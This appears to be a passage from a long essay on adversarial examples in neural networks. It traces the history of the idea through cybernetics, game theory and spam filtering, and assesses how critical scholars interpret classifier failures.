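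Still, KataGo seems to understand Go to some extent, though it lacks a general grasp of when a ring of stones is in danger. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs, or that there might always be another exploit however many people fixed. A year and a half of retraining had not ruled out the second possibility.

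### Know-how without reasons

Someone can do a thing well without being able to say how. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this knowing how, and gave the example of a witty person who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but has no recipe for them. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that neural networks have knowledge of this kind. It also argues that in most cases they do not provide knowledge with a rationale, which rests on theories or causes that explain why something is so and show where it stops being so.

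The paper borrows an example from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day and night follow each other within 24 hours, but this rule fails on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. An astronomer who knows why the sun rises can work out where the rule fails. Leibniz thought that animals are easy to catch because they rely only on past instances. Attackers exploit the same weakness in networks when they take a pattern that has always accompanied gibbons and add it to an image of a panda.

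On this view, a network can know how to recognise pandas even if someone can fool it. The paper mentions the gymnast Simone Biles, who could not perform her vaults at the 2020 Olympics although in general she knew how. The comparison is only partial, because Biles's problem was temporary, while an attacker with the right access can make an unchanged network fail on almost any picture at any time. It seems better to say that the network knows how to recognise pandas in pictures that nobody has tampered with. Whether that is enough depends on the use, since a translator can correct a bizarre mistake in a machine's draft, but the passengers in a self-driving car may not get the chance to correct one.

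The claim that networks cannot supply reasons is less convincing now. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that imitates people's step-by-step reasoning is itself reasoning, because the steps can produce new information. But the mistake by Opus 4.6 shows that a model can write down the right consideration and then not use it. This matters less in mathematics, because people or a computer can check the steps.

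### A proof that does not depend on the model's robustness

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The result also implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle.

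Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved, regardless of who or what wrote it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 attempts at a proof and 999 contain errors, perhaps because someone has tampered with its inputs. Lean rejects the 999 and accepts the correct one, which a mathematician can rely on as much as if the model had never made a mistake. She still has to trust Lean and check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, since tampering with the statement would be a better way to mislead her than tampering with the model.

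Unlike a proof, a label such as "panda" comes without steps to check, and someone who could check it independently for every picture would not need the classifier. Robustness therefore matters much more to people who use a classifier's labels than to people who use a model's checked proofs.

The proof also makes the first premise harder to accept. If the model behind it gives absurd answers to some specially built inputs, as the other networks described here do, then anyone who keeps the premise in its general form must accept that a system can settle a central question about waves without understanding it. Those who think the model must have understood the mathematics have to accept instead that a system can understand something and still be easy to fool.

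Some philosophical arguments would allow the second answer. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues, with mathematical reasoning as one of its cases, that a system can represent a problem's states and the transitions between them without understanding the problem. One could reply that the states might include problem-solving strategies and the motives behind an explanation. The paper answers that this reply puts the understanding into the states and so assumes what it was supposed to explain.

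But the Go results suggest a simpler answer, that a system can understand one thing and not another. Being fooled about a category is then evidence only about the system's understanding of that category and whatever depends on it. The evidence is stronger if the mistake persists after further training, as KataGo's did. A wrong answer about a panda is almost no evidence about a model's understanding of waves. An attack would be evidence about that if, for example, an irrelevant change of wording led the model to accept a false lemma about waves. That would be a reason to doubt that the model understood the lemma, though the theorem would still be proved.

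## How did knowledge come to be seen as a contest with an adversary?

The researchers who altered the panda picture were the only people trying to deceive GoogLeNet, yet they called the picture adversarial, a word that implies an opponent, rather than unstable or a worst case. The media scholar Théo Lepage-Richer argued in 2021 that this way of thinking goes back to the 1940s, when neural networks became part of cybernetics, the new study of control and communication in animals and machines. He calls it an adversarial epistemology because it treats knowledge as something people gain by overcoming an adversary whose existence they assume. In his view, it still influences research on adversarial examples.

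Researchers in both periods might think alike even if the later ones did not get the idea from the earlier ones, so the thesis needs evidence of influence as well as similarity.

### The neuron of 1943

In 1943 the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the self-taught logician Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that is either on or off. It has some inputs that excite it and others that inhibit it, and it fires at the next moment if

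x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ ≥ θ and no inhibiting input is active.

Each x is 1 if that exciting input is active and 0 if it isn't, and θ is the neuron's threshold. With two exciting inputs, a threshold of 1 makes the neuron compute "or", and a threshold of 2 makes it compute "and". An inhibiting input supplies "not". A network of such neurons can therefore evaluate any statement built with these three operations. McCulloch and Pitts claimed that large enough networks could embody any mental state a brain can have, as Lepage-Richer recounts in "Neural Media", his chapter of *Neural Networks* (2024), by Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman.

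In the same model, a brain's wiring limits what it can know, even without an opponent. When the "or" neuron fires, its state doesn't show whether its first input was active, its second, or both. A neuron that excites itself keeps firing after a single signal, so its firing shows that a signal arrived but not when. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that a brain built this way can have only incomplete knowledge of the world and of its own past.

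Real neurons are also unreliable, which McCulloch took up in the 1950s. He designed networks that compute the same function even when the thresholds of all their neurons drift together. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the same problem and relied on redundancy. If three neurons compute the same answer and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong with a probability of

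3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

Redundancy works because two of the three neurons rarely fail together by chance. An adversary who could choose which neurons fail would need to pick only two to make the vote wrong every time. A defense against random noise may therefore fail against an adversary, much as training on random noise did little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' networks.

### Wiener's predictor

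For the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the adversary was a real enemy. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research. The historian of science Peter Galison describes Wiener's work in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). Wiener set out to build a machine that would tell anti-aircraft gunners where a bomber was going to be, because a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, and a bomber flying at 100 metres per second covers two kilometres in that time.

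Radar followed the plane for some tens of seconds while the machine compiled statistics on its movements. In a simplified version of the calculation, p(t) is the plane's position at time t and T is the shell's flight time. The machine needs weights k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on that minimise the average squared error of the prediction:

E[(p(t + T) − k₀p(t) − k₁p(t − 1) − k₂p(t − 2) − …)²]

Wiener's predictor had to start afresh with every plane, because one pilot's data were of little use for predicting another. It never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, so it was useless to gunners. But the officials who saw it found even that uncanny, because a device made of circuits and gears seemed to anticipate what a person intended to do.

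The gunners could not see or question the pilot, so Wiener treated the pilot and the plane as a single "black box", described only by its inputs and outputs. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it did not matter whether the pilot, a design fault or the wind caused it. He then described the gunner on his own side in the same terms, as a series of delays between a decision, a movement of the controls and the turning of the gun.

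Galison calls this an ontology of the enemy, an idea of what kind of thing an enemy is. He contrasts it with two other views of the enemy from the same war. Allied propaganda often portrayed the Japanese as subhuman, and bomber crews had no psychological connection with the people in the cities far below them. Wiener's enemy was a calculating mechanism that people could model, and he soon extended the model to everyone. In 1943, he and his colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", whether in a person or a torpedo. By 1950 he held that humans did not differ from machines as objects of scientific study.

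The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition excluded nothing. A clock that happens to stop at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, and so would a brick that falls on a passer-by. Wiener accepted that a roulette wheel weighted to favour certain numbers was purposeful, but distinguished it from a guided missile, which corrects its course.

### Two devils

In 1950, Norbert Wiener described the scientist as playing a game against "the arch-enemy, disorganization", and asked whether this devil is Manichaean or Augustinian (quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*). The Manichaeans believed in an evil power that actively opposes the good, so a Manichaean devil would work against the scientist. Augustine regarded evil as a lack of something, so an Augustinian devil would be only the absence of order.

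Galison distinguishes Augustinian from Manichaean opponents by their strategy. An Augustinian opponent may be hard to work out but cannot change the rules, and Wiener saw nature this way. A Manichaean opponent bluffs and switches tactics to win. A chess player can threaten an attack on one side of the board to draw attention away from the other, but the laws of physics do not change because a physicist is close to discovering them.

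Wiener drew this distinction some sixty years before anyone built an adversarial example against a deep network, but it fits the results on image classifiers well. Random noise is an Augustinian problem, and a calculated perturbation is a Manichaean one. In the ImageNet networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested, random noise had to be about 400 times as large as a calculated perturbation to change a label.

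Wiener's predictor fits less well. The pilot was certainly trying to avoid being hit, but the formula minimises the average error over his past movements and assumes he will keep moving in much the same way. It makes no allowance for a pilot who knows how the machine works and deliberately changes his habits. In Wiener's terms, the machine treated a Manichaean enemy as an Augustinian one. Ordinary training on images also makes no allowance for an adversary, since it minimises the average loss over a fixed collection.

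### An opponent made for practice

Adversarial training looks like the purest case of what Lepage-Richer describes. The network improves by resisting attacks that the computer generates, so no real opponent is needed. The formula by Mądry and colleagues expresses this process as a contest between attack and training. If the resulting network knows anything about cats, that knowledge comes partly from training against an adversary its makers invented.

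This opponent is only half Manichaean, however, because it adapts whenever the network's weights change but must stay within the bound ε and always follows the gradient. Attackers outside the laboratory change the rules. Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses instead of altering the image file, and Athalye and colleagues found a different way around each kind of obfuscated gradient. A network that has learned to resist the attacks its makers assumed can therefore still be fooled by one they did not anticipate.

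The same procedure can also be described without an adversary. Engineers test a bridge design against the worst load it might have to carry because they want a guarantee that covers every load up to a limit, and considering the worst one is the simplest way to get it. Training against the worst perturbation within the bound does the same for images. It is hard to tell from the formula whether adversarial training reflects a view of knowledge as combat or only a wish for guarantees, but knowing where the formula came from helps.

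### Games against nature

Mądry and colleagues give an answer. They write that formulations of this type have a long history in robust optimisation, "going back to Wald". Abraham Wald was a statistician who, from 1939 on, studied how to choose a procedure without knowing the true state of the world. Let R(s, δ) be the average loss from using procedure δ when the true state is s. Wald's minimax rule picks the procedure whose worst case is least bad:

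min over δ of [ max over s of R(s, δ) ]

The idea is closely related to game theory, in which von Neumann had proved a minimax theorem in 1928. A gunner's problem shows how it differs from Wiener's approach. Suppose a pilot under fire has swerved left 70% of the time. The gunner hits him only if she aims to the side he chooses. If she relies on the average, she always aims left. She then hits 70% of the time if he keeps to his habit, but never if he finds out and swerves right. If she instead tosses a coin before each shot to choose a side, she hits half the time whatever he does. This lowers her hit rate by 20 percentage points against a pilot who keeps to his habit, but it protects her if he tries to outguess her. Many adversarially trained networks show a similar trade-off, losing some ordinary accuracy.

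Wald compared the statistician's position to a game against Nature. He recognised that Nature is not trying to win, but he prepared for the worst case as if it were hostile. Mądry and colleagues apply only part of this approach, taking the worst perturbation of each image but averaging over the images. The images are still drawn at random, and the adversary can only adjust their pixels.

Mądry and colleagues also compare their attacker to the one in modern cryptography. Cryptographers usually assume that an adversary can do only a limited amount of computation, because for most purposes it is impractical to require a code that is unbreakable even with unlimited time. Mądry and colleagues limit their attacker to methods that use the gradient. Both of the ideas they relate to adversarial training come from outside neural network research, and neither is Wiener's predictor.

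The two histories overlap somewhat, though. Von Neumann helped found game theory and also took part in the early cybernetics movement, so an idea could have passed from one circle to the other in the 1940s. Tracing adversarial training to Wald also leads back to that decade.

### The spammers

Spam filters faced a real opponent with something to gain. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that simple filters had worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their emails and break up suspicious words with punctuation. Standard methods for data that change over time did not solve the problem because they did not allow for changes made in response to the classifier.

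Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, each with its own costs and rewards. Classifier adds up a score for the words in an email and labels it spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down far enough, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered email is worth.

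Suppose an email's score has to fall by 2 to get past the filter. Misspelling a suspicious word lowers it by 1.5 but makes the offer harder to read, at a cost of 3. Adding three innocent words would lower it by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, at a cost of 1 each. The cheapest solution is to add all three words, which lowers the score by 2.1 at a cost of 3. This is worthwhile for a spammer who earns 5 from a delivered email, but not for one who earns 2. The attacker in adversarial training never makes this calculation, because it can make any change within a fixed bound without penalty and none beyond it.

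Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simple version of their game, but they set the approach aside for the general game, partly because there are too many possible classifiers. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible emails, and a classifier may label each of them either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers. Five features allow about 4.3 billion. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which they considered highly unrealistic for spammers. Instead, they let the players take turns. Classifier learns from untouched emails, Adversary finds the best reply, and Classifier then adjusts to that reply.

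Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* soon dropped another unrealistic assumption, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how much an attacker has to find out. By the time anyone fooled a deep network with a tiny perturbation, spam researchers were already modeling attackers with goals, costs and limited knowledge, the main parts of a threat model.

Spammers and the designers of email filters were also in a contest. As Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, spammers began in 2005 to put their messages inside pictures, where text filters could not read them. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images. The spammers then covered the pictures with random patterns like those websites use to block spammers' programs. This history is enough to explain why people who worked on the problem thought in terms of an adversary.

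### One discovery from two directions

Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date adversarial machine learning from 2014, when the work of Szegedy and colleagues became widely known, although security researchers had already been studying it for ten years. Their history of the field also contains the best available test of whether similar ideas must have a common source.

In 2013, Biggio and his colleagues were studying how spam and malware might evade detection. Another team had just reported that its most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear classifier, and had suggested that nonlinearity made such classifiers robust. Biggio's team suspected that the attack had failed because it was suited to linear classifiers. They used the classifier's gradient to design an attack for nonlinear ones, and it worked on neural networks too.

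Biggio's group had started with an adversary in mind, but Szegedy and colleagues reached much the same method without thinking about security. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to find out what networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected to see large changes to the background or to an object's shape. Their search closely resembles the one that Dalvi and colleagues had set for spammers, except that it minimizes a distance instead of a cost. Since two teams with such different aims arrived at nearly the same method in the same year, a resemblance between work from 2013 and work from 1943 is weak evidence that one descended from the other.

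The case also counts against the idea that assuming an adversary produced this knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues found the examples first and called them adversarial afterwards. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term, was on their team.

### Telling inheritance from resemblance

Scholars who compare manuscripts face a similar question. If two copies of a text agree on a correct reading, each scribe may have got it right independently, but if they share an odd mistake, one probably copied the other, or both copied an earlier text that had it. Useful ideas, like correct readings, tend to be found again by people with similar problems, so the best evidence that an idea was inherited is a shared detail that serves no purpose in its new setting.

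Biggio and Roli identify one such detail in recent work, the assumption that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible change. Szegedy and colleagues had reason to look for small changes, because they wanted to know how sensitive networks were. But small changes are a poor test of security, since an attacker will usually prefer a larger change that fools the system more reliably. Later researchers who studied security still used small perturbations, which suggests that they inherited the idea from the work on images. A comparable leftover from Wiener's predictor is hard to name. Average squared error is widely used in machine learning, but it serves a purpose there, and it is the part of Wiener's method that takes no account of an adversary.

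Descent also requires people or texts to carry an idea forward. For the years just after the war, Galison can point to the thousands of engineers and scientists who had worked with feedback and black boxes. The radar programme alone had spent two billion dollars, so a large audience already understood what Wiener was talking about. Galison does not say that cybernetics could only have begun this way. He also rejects the views that an idea keeps everything or nothing of its origin. Someone who wears a life jacket does not endorse the Nazis, who developed life jackets in concentration camps, but people who adopt cybernetics take on more of its military way of organising things than they may realise.

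For neural networks, the evidence of continuity is weaker in the middle of this history. Most researchers abandoned them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969, and psychologists and computer scientists revived them in the 1980s. If an adversarial epistemology had passed continuously from McCulloch to Goodfellow, we would expect to find it among the people who revived them. Lepage-Richer's own later work on one of these people, Geoffrey Hinton, found something different.

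In "Neural Media", he follows neural networks through three settings: the anatomy of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who described neurons as separate units in 1888, McCulloch's psychiatry and Hinton's computer science. He argues that all three shared a commitment to experiment that involved managing people's bodies and devaluing what they knew. He presents Hinton's work in Canada as an answer to problems of organisation, such as how to get useful results from a network of simple units or from a scattered workforce. "Neural Media" does not mention adversarial examples, and nobody was trying to fool Hinton's networks, which learned to recognise speech sounds and handwritten numbers on envelopes.

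In this account, McCulloch's opponent, if he had one, was illness, and the harm fell on the people who were ill. He had injured the brains of cats and applied strychnine, a nerve poison, to those of monkeys to trace connections between regions. The 1943 paper claimed that "diseased mentality can be understood without loss of scope or rigour" in terms of neurophysiology, with no need for patients to describe their experience. From 1944 he had funding for a trial in which 25 patients diagnosed with schizophrenia received electroshocks three times a week. Some improved and others did not, so he proposed that schizophrenia was really two diseases, an idea that later proved wrong.

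None of this strictly contradicts the 2021 thesis, which ties the adversarial outlook to cyberneticists' adoption of neural networks rather than to the invention of the networks. But it shows how much the adversarial theme depends on which episodes a historian selects. A historian who starts with Wiener and ends with Goodfellow will write a history of neural networks about adversaries, while one who chooses Ramón y Cajal and Hinton will write about experiment and management.

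In *Pragmatism at War* (2001), Galison suggests that engagement with a "hidden enemy" affected how physicists worked during the long conflict from 1939 to 1989. Machine-learning researchers could have absorbed the same habits from the engineering culture around them without reading Wiener. However, an influence that reached so many sciences would not explain much about neural networks in particular. This explanation would be more convincing if researchers in places with little military science had described the same failures in other terms.

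The most obvious similarities between ideas are the least informative about their origins. Biggio and Roli built on the methods of Dalvi and colleagues and other researchers, not on ancient Chinese strategy, though they open their discussions of threats and attacks with sayings from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*, which they date to 500 BC. For adversarial examples in images, the most useful evidence would be drafts or letters from 2013 that show why a team with no enemy in mind chose the word "adversarial", and whether they took it from spam filtering, game theory or no particular source.

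## What do critical scholars take these failures to reveal?

Some critical scholars treat these failures as evidence about the machine and the institutions that built it, though the word "adversarial" draws attention to whoever altered the panda picture. Matteo Pasquinelli writes about adversarial attacks directly, as do Fabian Offert and Peter Bell. Lucy Suchman's chapter on neural networks and Louise Amoore's article on doubt discuss the limits of such systems more generally, so applying them to altered images goes beyond what Suchman and Amoore wrote.

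### An instrument with built-in faults

In *How a Machine Learns and Fails*, Pasquinelli (2019) thinks machine learning is better compared to optical instruments than to brains. Like a microscope or a telescope, machine learning picks up patterns that people could not otherwise perceive, but it also distorts them. In his analogy, the training data project a beam of light, which the algorithm and the model bend out of proportion before it returns to the world.

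Some of the bias comes from society, because the data record an unequal world. People add more when they select and label the examples. Pasquinelli argues that the model then amplifies both kinds of bias because it has to compress the data, which pulls unusual cases towards an average. In a later essay, he and the artist Vladan Joler put the size of the ImageNet photographs at about 150 gigabytes and that of Inception v3, a network trained on them, at 92 megabytes, a compression of roughly 1,600 to 1.

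He calls the "undetection of the new" the ultimate limit of such models. A model compares each input with patterns from past data, so in his view it cannot recognise something that appears only once, such as a new metaphor, a new joke or a mysterious object in the middle of the road. He thinks adversarial attacks work for the same reason. They exploit blind spots, sometimes with patterns that people design "knowing that an AI 'mind' has never seen them".

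The essay with Joler describes a doctored turtle that a network took for a rifle and stickers that could make a car read a 50 km/h sign as 120. It compares an adversarial example to a sabot, the wooden shoe that, according to legend, workers used to wreck machines. Another of its examples is HyperFace, a textile by the artist Adam Harvey that makes face-detection software find many faces where there are none. Harvey is less hopeful about sabotage. In *On computer vision*, he calls neural networks "anti-fragile" and says that people mostly use adversarial attacks to fortify them. Adversarial training does fortify a network, but only if someone retrains it, and it has never removed the weakness completely.

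### Has the network never seen it?

Taken literally, "never seen" explains very little. A network has never seen its ordinary test images either, and it classifies most of them correctly.

Perhaps Pasquinelli means that an adversarial image is unlike anything in the training data. But the altered panda is an ordinary photograph with a change too small to see, and the direction of that change matters far more than its novelty. Random noise of the same size would make the photograph just as new to the network, yet the network's answer would almost certainly stay the same.

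His explanation fits the object in the road much better. That failure is a case of distribution shift, which requires different remedies than small calculated perturbations do, so the two failures probably have different causes.

It also helps somewhat with the random static that networks confidently label as digits. Pasquinelli has another name for this kind of mistake, "machine apophenia", after the human tendency to see meaningful patterns in random data. He attributes it to underfitting, a model's failure to learn the patterns in its training data, but the networks that accepted static as digits had learned those patterns well enough to do well on ordinary test images.

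A more charitable reading draws on Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. Real images hardly vary in some directions, so ordinary training does little to control how a network responds to changes along them. Two networks trained on similar photographs could easily share this kind of gap, so transfer alone does not rule out an explanation in terms of gaps. But a shared gap does not explain why the networks often agree on a particular wrong answer. The shifted-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is another difficulty for this explanation. If perturbations can contain patterns that also occur in real photographs, then the network they were designed to fool had, in that sense, already seen such patterns many times.

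Pasquinelli and Joler's "The Nooscope Manifested" quotes Goodfellow and colleagues on how adversarial examples transfer between models, and concludes that all machine-learning models may share a mathematical vulnerability. This conclusion fits poorly with the essay's earlier claim that people design adversarial examples by knowing what a machine has never seen.

"Blind spot" is also a misleading name for what happened with the panda, because GoogLeNet reacted strongly to a speckle that people cannot see. The name better fits the images made by Jacobsen and colleagues, in which everything visible changed while the network's scores stayed the same.

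Pasquinelli's broader point about compression has more technical support. Features that share neurons interfere with each other, which is close to what he means by an instrument that distorts what it shows by compressing it, and to what Buckner calls an artefact. But the evidence that this interference makes networks easy to fool is much weaker for photographs than for artificial tasks, so nobody has shown that compression is the main cause of the vulnerability.

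### Can a model produce anything new?

Pasquinelli ties models' vulnerability to their lack of creativity, arguing that a model cannot generate novelty for much the same reason that it cannot detect novelty. Asked whether AI can create works that are not imitations of the past, he answers "not really". He says it will never produce Rimbaud's line "I is another" from a statistical analysis of a million newspapers. A new metaphor would be a vector, a list of numbers, unlike any of the old ones, and the next step of the calculation would tend to erase it.

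This no longer holds as a general claim. OpenAI's models have since proved the local smoothing conjecture, and they had no earlier proof to imitate, because nobody had found one in 35 years. Pasquinelli presented his claim as a logical limit, so a single exception is enough to refute it.

A narrower version of Pasquinelli's argument may still hold. Following the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco, he says that a real metaphor breaks a rule and invents another. A machine-checked proof breaks no rules, so he could say that the models found something new within an existing system of rules but did not invent a new system. That difference is real, but most human mathematicians never invent a new system either, and nobody concludes that they only imitate the past. He would also have to give up his original argument that a model can only improvise "within the borders of the categories that are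 set by the training data".

The Go program KataGo is evidence against a link between imitating people and being easy to fool. It learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, so it was not just repeating human games. Yet it loses to players who know how to trap its rings of stones.

Pasquinelli's claim about recognition is better supported. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot identify anything that is not on the list, and proofs in mathematics do not change that. If a zoologist photographed an unknown species, GoogLeNet would give the photo one of its existing labels.

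### Better pictures or a different way of seeing

Critics of image recognition often focus on the training images and ask for more diverse ones. Fabian Offert and Peter Bell, who combine computer science with the study of images, think this overlooks part of the problem. They define "perceptual bias" as the difference between how we reasonably expect a machine to represent the visual world and how it actually does. People see an object as one coherent thing, but a convolutional network spreads its representation of the object over many neurons, each of which also helps detect other objects.

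Their main evidence is feature visualisation, a technique for finding out what a neuron responds to. The computer starts from static and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron more active. In simplified form, it looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the neuron's activity and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, for example for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ at zero, the result is nearly always a fine-grained pattern that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Offert and Bell call such patterns adversarial examples, which is a broader use of the term than usual, since nobody began with a picture that the network had classified correctly.

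As the penalty weight λ rises, recognisable shapes appear, but they come partly from the choice of penalty. Some researchers search only among pictures that an image generator can produce, which rules out static. Offert and Bell conclude that the easier such a picture is to read, the less it shows of how the network sees, and they call the difference between the human and machine perspectives "irreconcilable".

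That claim goes too far. The most robust classifiers that Salvatore and colleagues tested turned static into a few recognisable animals. An ordinary network rarely does this without help, so adversarial training had brought the network's way of seeing somewhat closer to ours. Offert and Bell deliberately left such changes to the network out of their study, arguing that industry had little incentive to make them and that thousands of ordinary networks were already in use. Those are good reasons for studying ordinary networks, but they do not show that the difference between a network's way of seeing and ours is permanent.

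Changing the training data can also change which features a network relies on to recognise images. Geirhos and colleagues did this with stylised photographs, and Ilyas and colleagues with reconstructed training images. Both teams altered the images based on what they knew of the network's biases, rather than just collecting more varied photographs. This supports Offert and Bell's view that one has to study those biases to know what to fix.

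Offert has since applied similar ideas to newer systems. In *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan argue that the image generator DALL·E kept reproducing whiteness as a hidden norm despite OpenAI's efforts to "debias" it. According to AI Forensics, Offert's project *Vector Media* is about embedding, the step in which a network turns pictures, texts or other media into lists of numbers it can compare. It holds that networks take ideologies from datasets and also encode them in their internal architecture. For adversarial examples, however, the boundary measurements by Paiton and colleagues point more to training than to architecture.

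### Doubts that the output leaves out

In *Doubtful Algorithms*, the political geographer Louise Amoore draws partly on interviews with people who design deep-learning systems for border and immigration control. One designer said that he "plays with" his neural networks. He adjusts the weights, watches the risk scores move towards or away from a target, and takes the model to the border operations team to try it out. A small adjustment can change a traveller's score and so change the decision about them, but the system outputs only a single number between 0 and 1. Amoore argues that this number puts the decision "beyond doubt", even though the work behind it was full of doubts.

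Her main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. NASA had put the chance of a failed mission at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked people who had worked on the components to write down their own estimates. The engineers who worked on the seals wrote 1 in 25, and those who worked on the main engines wrote 1 in 200.

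NASA had taken reassurance from 24 earlier flights without a lost mission. If the real risk was 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.38,

so the record gave little reason to reject the seal engineers' estimate. The cold made it even less informative, because the temperature at launch was 28 degrees Fahrenheit and no earlier launch had taken place below 53.

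GoogLeNet's 99.3% for "gibbon" illustrates Amoore's point well, though her article does not mention adversarial examples. Softmax divides all the probability among the labels on the list, leaving none for the possibility that the picture shows something else or that someone has tampered with the file.

Her remedy of recovering the doubts that an output leaves out works less well here than in the Challenger case, where the engineers did have such doubts. There is no sign that GoogLeNet's calculation contained a recoverable doubt about the gibbon. Checking the result against other networks might not help either, since an attack designed against one often fools the rest. The doubt has to come from someone who knows how easy the system is to fool, or who looks at the picture.

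This also counts against Amoore's claim that nobody can stand outside an algorithm and judge whether it is right. Anyone can look at the altered picture and see a panda. Her claim is more convincing for a risk score, because a border officer cannot tell by looking at a traveller what that person will do next year.

Amoore also doubts that pointing out errors is effective criticism, because designers feed the errors back into the next model. Adversarial training does this, but retraining KataGo did not stop new attacks on it. An error that persists after retraining is a stronger objection to a system than she allows.

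Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* (2020) develops the argument at book length. According to McElroy, in *Cloud Ethics Review*, Amoore rejects the idea that companies can put things right by disclosing parts of their source code, and starts instead from the "opacity, partiality, and illegibility" of every account, human or algorithmic. *For cloud ethics* adds that the algorithms she describes process data without regard to its meaning, such as whether an image shows a cat.

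Research on adversarial examples supports her point about disclosure. Researchers have had complete access to the weights of many networks for more than a decade, which lets them calculate exactly which change will fool a network, but they still disagree about why such changes work. The comparison between people and algorithms needs more care, because a person's judgment can be as hard to explain as a network's but harder to overturn. Expert birdwatchers may be no better than a network at explaining how they recognise a flycatcher, but a faint speckle will not make them call it a gull.

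### Closed worlds

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, asks what the idea of a "neural network" leaves out. In her chapter in the book by Dhaliwal and colleagues, she argues that research on neural networks depends on cognitivism, the view that intelligence consists of representations inside the head that correspond to a world outside it. She examines an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton says that "we are neural nets" but, when the interviewer presses him on a technique that has no counterpart in the brain, calls his work "neuro-inspired, not a neural model". Suchman objects that Hinton treats the brain as a model while the comparison holds and as mere inspiration once it fails.

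She contrasts him with the neuroscientist Gillian Einstein, who studied how female genital cutting affects the nervous system. Einstein worked with fourteen Somali-Canadian women, whom she treated as colleagues. Standard pain scores, physiological measurements and the women's own accounts did not correspond in any simple way. Einstein took this as a reason to include more of the body, and of the women's lives, in her study, rather than discarding what didn't fit. According to Suchman, neural network researchers do the reverse. They work in closed worlds, where they fix the data and the permitted outputs in advance and measure progress on a small set of standard tasks.

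Suchman mentions that neural networks are brittle but does not discuss adversarial examples. She borrows Lepage-Richer's phrase "adversarial epistemology", but the adversaries she means are a brain that hides its workings and the rival theories about how to uncover them.

Her argument still applies to parts of the research. A list of 1,000 labels is a closed world, and so is a threat model that lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most ε. Sharif and colleagues worked outside that threat model with their printed glasses. A classifier also has to output a label from one grid of numbers, whereas a person who is unsure about a picture can look for longer, move closer or ask where it came from.

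But closed worlds cannot be the whole explanation. Few domains are more closed than Go, which has a finite board and fixed rules, yet opponents beat KataGo with legal moves. In mathematics, closure is even an advantage, because a computer can check a model's proof only when the axioms and rules are fixed in advance.

Suchman regards the inability to deal with novelty as a symptom of a fundamental difference between computing and the knowledge people gain by taking part in a shared way of life. The adversarial results neither prove nor refute this. They would bear on it more directly if systems that learned by acting among people resisted perturbations better than equally accurate systems trained on fixed sets of images.

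### Who decides what counts as an error?

The definition of an adversarial example depends on h(x), the label a person would give the image. Technical papers rarely specify which person. Pasquinelli points out that the handwritten digits in the standard collection came from only two groups, American high-school students and employees of the Census Bureau. People outside those groups may write a 7 differently. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Labelling its 14 million pictures took nine years of manual work, much of it by people hired online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The ImageNet team removed "terrorist" and similar categories after the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to them.

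Engineers call such labels the ground truth. In Amoore's view, this makes whether an algorithm's output counts as true depend on the data, because a network counts as right when it agrees with the labels. Robust accuracy also depends on the labels. Suppose a network under attack still gives the official label for 700 of 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 70%. If a second group of people rejects 100 of those 700 labels and accepts the other 900 official labels, the same network under the same attack scores 60% by their labels.

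The two groups would hardly differ for pandas, but some categories are wrong from the start. Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their ID photographs. In principle, no small perturbation might change that network's output, and its robust accuracy would then equal its ordinary accuracy, but using it to label anyone a criminal would still be unjustified.

Technical researchers have paid some attention to labels. Goodfellow described the human labeller as only a stand-in for the truth, and Bartoldson and colleagues checked thousands of attacked images by eye. But they wanted to know whether the attack had changed what the picture showed, while critics ask whether the category should have been on the list and who had the power to put it there. Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, argues that when states come to understand their problems through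 a model's output, this changes politics itself as well as administration.

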